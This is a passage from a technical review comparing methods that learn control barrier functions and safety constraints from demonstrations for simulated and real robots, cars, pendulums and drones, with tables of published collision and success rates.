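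In the small grid, if a demonstrator went from C3 to A3 through B2 out of habit, the integer program would label B3 certainly unsafe. If another demonstration later passed through B3, the program would have no solution, which would at least show that an assumption is wrong. A classifier outputs a value between the two labels instead, without revealing the conflict.

Knowing the goal does not fully resolve the case of the two roads either. Suppose both roads bend right, and the reference controller takes the shortest line through the bend, across the strip on the right. Drivers on both roads stay within 0.3 m of the centre, so the method marks the strip as hazardous on both, even though it has potholes on one road and is clean asphalt on the other.

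Allowing for imperfect demonstrators reduces these errors but can leave real hazards undetected. If a demonstration's cost may be up to 10% higher than that of the best safe trajectory, only trajectories with a cost below 1/1.1 of the demonstration's are certain to be unsafe. For the 63 m route around the circle, the threshold is 57 m, so the 40 m route across the middle is still certain to be unsafe. A hazard that lengthens the trip by only 5% yields no certain counterexample and may end up inside C.

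Chou and colleagues used a more gradual cutoff when they recorded people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated routes below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe, and lowered the assumed probability of being unsafe from one to zero between 90% and 100%. The map they recovered was less accurate than in their tests with optimal demonstrations. Kim and colleagues added random noise to their expert's actions and also failed to recover the exact rule, but a controller trained under the learned rule was as safe as the noisy expert and performed better.

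A wrong cost function can cause either kind of error. If it leaves out something the demonstrator dislikes, such as cobbles, it can assign safe routes a lower cost than the demonstrated one, which leads to false unsafe errors. If it includes something the demonstrator doesn't mind, it can assign a dangerous route too high a cost. Suppose the researcher wrongly assumes that drivers dislike wet ground, and the statue stands in a large puddle. The route through the puddle no longer has a lower cost than the demonstrated route, so it yields no counterexample, and h may stay positive over the statue, which is a false safe error.

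A reference controller that already avoids the middle of the car park creates the same gap, because it never produces states there to label. The gap may be harmless while the filter corrects that controller, but it becomes dangerous when someone connects a different controller or sets a new destination.

### Sorting the avoided states before labelling them

A controller that takes a forbidden shortcut still spends most of the trip in safe states. If all the states it visits are labelled unsafe, many of the labels contradict the demonstrations. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) initially leaves these states unlabelled. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on known members of a class and a mixture of members and non-members. Here the demonstrated states are the known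 members of the safe class, and the controller's states are the mixture.

In each round, the method trains a controller to maximise the known reward under the current classifier and runs it from the demonstrators' starting points. It keeps only trajectories whose reward is high enough compared with that of the demonstration from the same start. A state on a kept trajectory counts as reliably unsafe if its average distance to the nearest few demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. This leaves a gap next to the demonstrations, so the method adds one more state from each trajectory, the one closest to those already selected. It then trains a new classifier on the demonstrations and all the unsafe states selected so far. Without the states from earlier rounds, the classifier would tend to stop marking an obstacle as unsafe once the controller had learned to avoid it.

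(The published reward test works as intended only for positive rewards. In their task with a robot arm in three dimensions, the reward is minus the path length, and an allowance of 3% for imperfect demonstrators would admit routes up to 3% longer than the demonstration.)

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes a simpler variant that trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from all the high-reward trajectories and then shifts the classifier's threshold.

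The distance threshold plays much the same role as ε did for the shell. According to Peng and Billard, in simple position tasks it roughly indicates how far the demonstrations stay from the obstacle. With a threshold near zero, almost every undemonstrated state on a kept trajectory counts as unsafe, while too large a threshold can make the method miss obstacles close to the demonstrations. When the state combines angles, speeds and positions, Peng and Billard rescale the variables and instead choose what percentage of states to count as unsafe. For a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, they guessed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained controller were unsafe.

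With ten demonstrations of the three-dimensional arm task, the classifier found 94% of the truly unsafe region, but only 48% of the region it marked as unsafe was truly unsafe. A controller trained under this classifier broke the true rule in 0.5% of its steps. A barrier function trained on these labels would make the filter cautious but fairly safe, at least near the routes the controller had tried.

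### An imitator instead of a reference controller

Vishwakarma and colleagues need no cost or reference controller, because they contrast the expert's states with those of a learner trained to imitate it. The learner's states are weaker evidence of danger, since they are mistakes rather than attractive alternatives that the expert turned down. A learner may leave the expert's path by turning into a wall or by drifting harmlessly to one side, and the method labels both as unsafe.

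They use h itself as the classifier, so there is no separate step in which labels pass from one network to another. For a step from s to s′, with q = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)) as before, training h maximises

E_expert[q] − E_learner[q] − λ₁ E[(‖∇q‖ − 1)²] + λ₂ (E_expert[m + h]₊ + E_learner[m − h]₊)

Here E is an average over the steps or states of the expert, the learner or a mixture of the two, m is a margin, and the λ's are weights. The first two terms contrast the expert with the learner. The third keeps the slope of q close to 1 between the two groups, which stabilises training. The last raises h at the expert's states and lowers it at the learner's. The learner's reward increases with q, which trains it to take steps like the expert's.

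The last term differs from the one in the three-term loss. As published, it keeps decreasing as h rises at an expert state, even after h reaches the margin, and it stops correcting h once h falls below −m, where the error is largest. The loss also requires only that q be higher for the expert than for the learner, not that q be at least zero, so a low loss does not show that the derivative condition holds.

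The researchers tested this loss by adding it to existing imitation methods. GAIL and AIRL train a network that maps what the robot observes to an action, while MPAIL plans a few steps ahead. The methods were trained in a simulated maze whose horizontal walls changed position, and the simulated test added a vertical wall. The researchers also ran a real wheeled robot through four new arrangements of obstacles, five times each.

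| Method | Collisions in simulation | Collisions, real robot | Goal reached, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier loss | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier loss | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| AIRL | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| AIRL with barrier loss | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The planner gives the strongest result because it avoided collisions and usually reached the goal on the real robot. In simulation, though, its average task reward fell from 0.46 to 0.34. GAIL's lack of collisions on the real robot is less impressive, since a robot that almost never reaches its goal may meet fewer obstacles. Even with no collisions in twenty runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

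## How the labelling methods compare in tests

Yang and Sibai ran the broadest comparison of these methods. They trained barrier functions on unsafe labels from four sources: the outermost demonstrated states (edge relabelling), states that unlikely actions lead to, a classifier trained against a reference controller (inverse-constraint labels), and the actual safety rule. The last two used the same training states, so any difference in their results comes from the labels.

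### Four simulated systems

The first system is a robot that sets its velocity directly. It starts at least 3 units from the centre of a round obstacle of radius 1, and its goal is roughly on the opposite side. The second is an inverted pendulum that must keep its angle and angular velocity within narrow limits. The third is a Dubins car, which moves at a fixed speed and can only steer. It must pass a square obstacle to reach its goal. The fourth is a drone that flies in a vertical plane. It starts about 2 units above the ground, tilted by 72°, and must right itself and climb to a target.

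Automatic controllers with safety filters supplied the demonstrations, from 60 for the drone to 150 for the robot. The table gives the percentages of runs that failed, reached the goal, and did neither before time ran out. Failure means a collision or, for the pendulum, leaving its limits.

| | Edge relabelling | Inverse-constraint labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 0 / 9.8 / 90.2 | 0 / 80.6 / 19.4 | 0 / 86.2 / 13.8 |
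| Pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 / 0 | 0.2 / 99.8 / 0 | 0.6 / 99.4 / 0 |
| Dubins car | 69.3 / 6.4 / 24.3 | 1.8 / 97.6 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 / 0.1 |
| Drone | 75.0 / 0 / 25.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 / 5.7 | 1.5 / 98.0 / 0.5 |

With labels from unlikely actions, the pendulum failed in 2.8% of runs, while the drone crashed in 65.7% and reached its target in 2.8%. This method also did no better than inverse-constraint labels on either measure for the robot and the car.

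Of the three methods that do not use the safety rule, inverse-constraint labels clearly performed best. The order of the other two is uncertain because their crash rates for the drone, 75.0% and 65.7%, each have a published spread of more than 20 percentage points.

The table understates how well inverse-constraint labels can work for the drone, because it uses the faster training variant with the grid search. With the slower variant, the drone crashed in 9.3% of runs and succeeded in 87.6%. This halves the difference in success rate between inverse-constraint labels and true labels, from 20.8 percentage points to 10.4.

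### The same error can stop a robot or crash a car

Edge relabelling caused no collisions for the simple robot but caused them in most runs with the car and the drone, probably because the robot can stop. If the learned safe set C leaves out the ground between the robot and its goal, the filter holds the robot where it is until time runs out, so the run fails without a collision.

A car with a fixed speed cannot wait at the edge of C. If safe states wrongly labelled unsafe block its way, it may reach a state where no allowed action satisfies the derivative condition, and the filter can then no longer protect it. Overly cautious labels can therefore cause collisions, so one cannot tell from a high collision rate alone whether C was too large or too small.

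Even with the true labels, the robot failed to reach its goal in 13.8% of runs, probably because of deadlock. When the goal is almost directly behind the obstacle, the allowed action closest to driving straight ahead is to slow down and stop. The success rate therefore depends on the reference controller as well as the barrier function.

The pendulum task is too easy to separate the methods well. Solving the published equations shows that the reference controller, with no filter, would stay within the limits from about nine in ten of the starting states given for the demonstrations. More than a fifth of those states are also close enough to upright to count as having reached the goal. If the test runs started from the same range, a 95% success rate is weak evidence that the filter works. The lead of inverse-constraint labels over true labels doesn't mean much either. The published spreads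 are consistent with five batches of 100 runs, in which case a failure rate of 0.2% would be one failure and 0.6% would be three.

### What the label maps show

Yang and Sibai also plotted the pendulum's labels by angle and angular velocity. With unlikely actions, safe and unsafe labels overlap, as they did on the rail.

Edge relabelling avoids this overlap but marks states near the origin as unsafe, although the origin is the goal. The cause is probably uneven density. Every demonstration slows down as it approaches the origin, so the recorded states are closer together there. The program then treats the border of this dense region as the edge of the data, as it did with the unevenly spaced states on a line.

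The inverse-constraint labels came closest to the true ones. They were mostly correct both for states outside the limits and for states from which the pendulum could no longer avoid leaving them. For example, suppose the pendulum is at an angle of 0.145, where the limit is 0.15, and is moving outwards at 0.25 per second. Even with the strongest action in the range that Yang and Sibai searched, it would move about 0.006 further before stopping, which takes it past the limit. An unsafe label is therefore correct, although the pendulum is still within the limits. This fits Qadri and colleagues' finding that inverse constraint learning recovers states from which failure is inevitable.

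The plots for the simple robot show the learned functions instead of the labels. The function trained with edge relabelling outlined the obstacle well but classed some of the ground that the demonstrators had crossed as unsafe, which is consistent with the method's lack of collisions and low success rate. The function trained on unlikely actions did not outline the obstacle accurately.

The maps are better evidence about C than the collision rates, but Yang and Sibai compared them only by eye. The system has two state variables, so they could have checked a fine grid and counted the false safe and false unsafe states. They also showed no such maps for the car or the drone, where the methods differed most in collisions.

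### The threshold and the source of the training states

Yang and Sibai varied the inverse-constraint threshold δ for the robot and the car, and found that a poor choice can make both collision and success rates much worse. The effects of a poor choice can also build up during training, because δ determines which states the controller avoids, and the states it visits become the classifier's next training data. They report that 0.6 consistently gave strong results, although they used 0.3 for the pendulum.

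The other methods have similar settings, so a weak result may partly reflect poor tuning. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on the soft penalty, describes this problem for the method based on unlikely actions. With a high density threshold such as 0.1, Tabbara and Sibai often had to retune the loss weights and margins as well, or the barrier function took the same value at every state. A fairer comparison would run every method over a range of settings and plot success against collisions.

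Which controller generated the training states mattered less. When Yang and Sibai trained the final barrier function on states from all the earlier filtered runs, instead of states from the unfiltered reference controller, the simple robot's collision rate rose from 0 to 2.2% and its success rate fell from 80.6% to 78.6%. They suspect that runs with the early filters, which were trained with a still-inaccurate classifier, reached different states from runs with the final filter.

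Safety can depend on the barrier function as well as the labels. Yang and Sibai also controlled the drone using only the classifier and its grid search. The drone crashed in 32.1% of runs with a grid of 100 by 100 actions and in 24.2% with one of 300 by 300, compared with 17.1% with the barrier function. The finer grid also took seven times as long to compute as the barrier function's filter. A search that checks only one step ahead may detect the ground too late, whereas the derivative condition limits how fast the drone can approach it. The barrier function had almost no advantage for the simple robot, which can stop at once.

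### How the test favours inverse-constraint labels

Inverse-constraint learning receives the reference controller in addition to the demonstrations and the dynamics. The other two methods do not use the controller to make their labels. The result for inverse-constraint learning therefore reflects both the quality of the algorithm and the value of knowing what the demonstrator was trying to do.

This extra information was also unusually reliable. For the robot and the pendulum, the demonstrator was the reference controller with a correct safety filter, so every detour indicated danger. The test used no human demonstrators, who also make detours for other reasons.

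Each demonstrator in Yang and Sibai's test was also a single, consistent controller. Yu and colleagues found in simulation that a standard learned barrier function did worse when its training data came from several controllers with randomised settings. That barrier function also learned from collisions, so the result does not apply directly to methods that learn only from safe demonstrations. Still, data from a group of human drivers would probably be harder for all of these methods than Yang and Sibai's data.

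Finally, the filters had to correct the same reference controller that had produced the states for the inverse-constraint labels, so these labels were densest in the regions that mattered for the test. Wrongly labelling an unsafe state as safe would not affect the collision rate if this controller never visited that state.

Tabbara and Sibai found that the choice of controller can matter a lot. They trained barrier functions on unlikely-action labels for a robot like the one above and combined them with three controllers.

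| Controller behind the filter | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates safe recordings | 0% | 7.8% |
| Imitates all recordings | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| Heads for the goal | 100% | 0% |

The method and training data were the same in all three rows, but the collision rate ranged from 0 to 100%. Someone who tested only the first controller might have concluded that C contained no unsafe states.

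### Whether the ranking holds elsewhere

These results support the low ranking of unlikely-action labels when demonstrations lie close together. The rest of the ranking has less support because the other recent comparisons leave out both edge relabelling and Yang and Sibai's inverse-constraint method.

Tayal and colleagues tested several barrier functions on a Dubins car that must avoid a round obstacle. Each barrier function served as a filter that corrected a controller imitating the recorded demonstrations.

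| Filter | Runs without a collision | States from which the car stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 42.5% |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 92.5% | 81.9% |
| Unlikely actions | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Soft penalty of Tabbara and Sibai | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| Tayal and colleagues | 98.3% | 92.6% |

The method of Robey and colleagues and the unlikely-action method are practically tied. They differ by 0.4 points, less than the published spread of either, and their order reverses when the researchers add a medium amount of noise to the actions. Both did far better than the two weaker methods on Yang and Sibai's drone.

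The data probably explain much of this. Tayal and colleagues started the car in 1,500 random states and steered it at random instead of using safe demonstrations, and they knew the failure rule. Random steering covers the state space far more evenly than an expert heading for a goal. It also gives the unlikely-action method few unlikely actions to find. If every steering action between −1 and 1 is equally likely, each has a density of 0.5, so with an accurate model the method would label no action unlikely at any threshold below that.

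The last column of the table comes closer to measuring the learned set, but it still describes how the filtered car behaves, which is why even the imitating controller, which has no barrier function, has a value there. Given the car's speed and steering limits, no controller could exceed about 95%, because from some states in front of the obstacle even the tightest turn ends in a collision. With either of the two older methods, the car therefore crashed from roughly one in eight of the states where it could have stayed safe. Tayal and colleagues describe these methods as conservative, but this crash rate does not show that C was too small, since false safe errors also cause crashes.

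Another test used a boat whose own speed is at most 1 in a current that reaches 2, so it cannot always hold its position. The paper's own method kept 97.6% of runs safe. The best of the eight methods compared with it, by Robey and colleagues, kept 88.4% safe. The eight included several that learn a controller directly under a limit on total cost.

For more complex machines, published results differ on how the unlikely-action method fails. Tayal and colleagues report that on a set of simulated walking and swimming robots with speed limits, it often draws boundaries so restrictive that they reduce performance. Tabbara and Sibai found the opposite on two of the same machines, the swimmer and the hopper. With the filter, the average reward for moving forward rose from 0.32 to 0.39 for the swimmer and from 0.29 to 0.35 for the hopper, but both broke the speed limit more. The two groups may have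 used different thresholds or reference controllers, either of which could change the result.

Inverse constraint learning can also mislabel states. Earlier versions push every state the learner visits towards "unsafe". Researchers had mostly tested them on simple limits on a single variable, and Peng and Billard found that they did relatively poorly on curved boundaries. The method of Vishwakarma and colleagues can't be ranked yet, because they compared it only with imitation methods.
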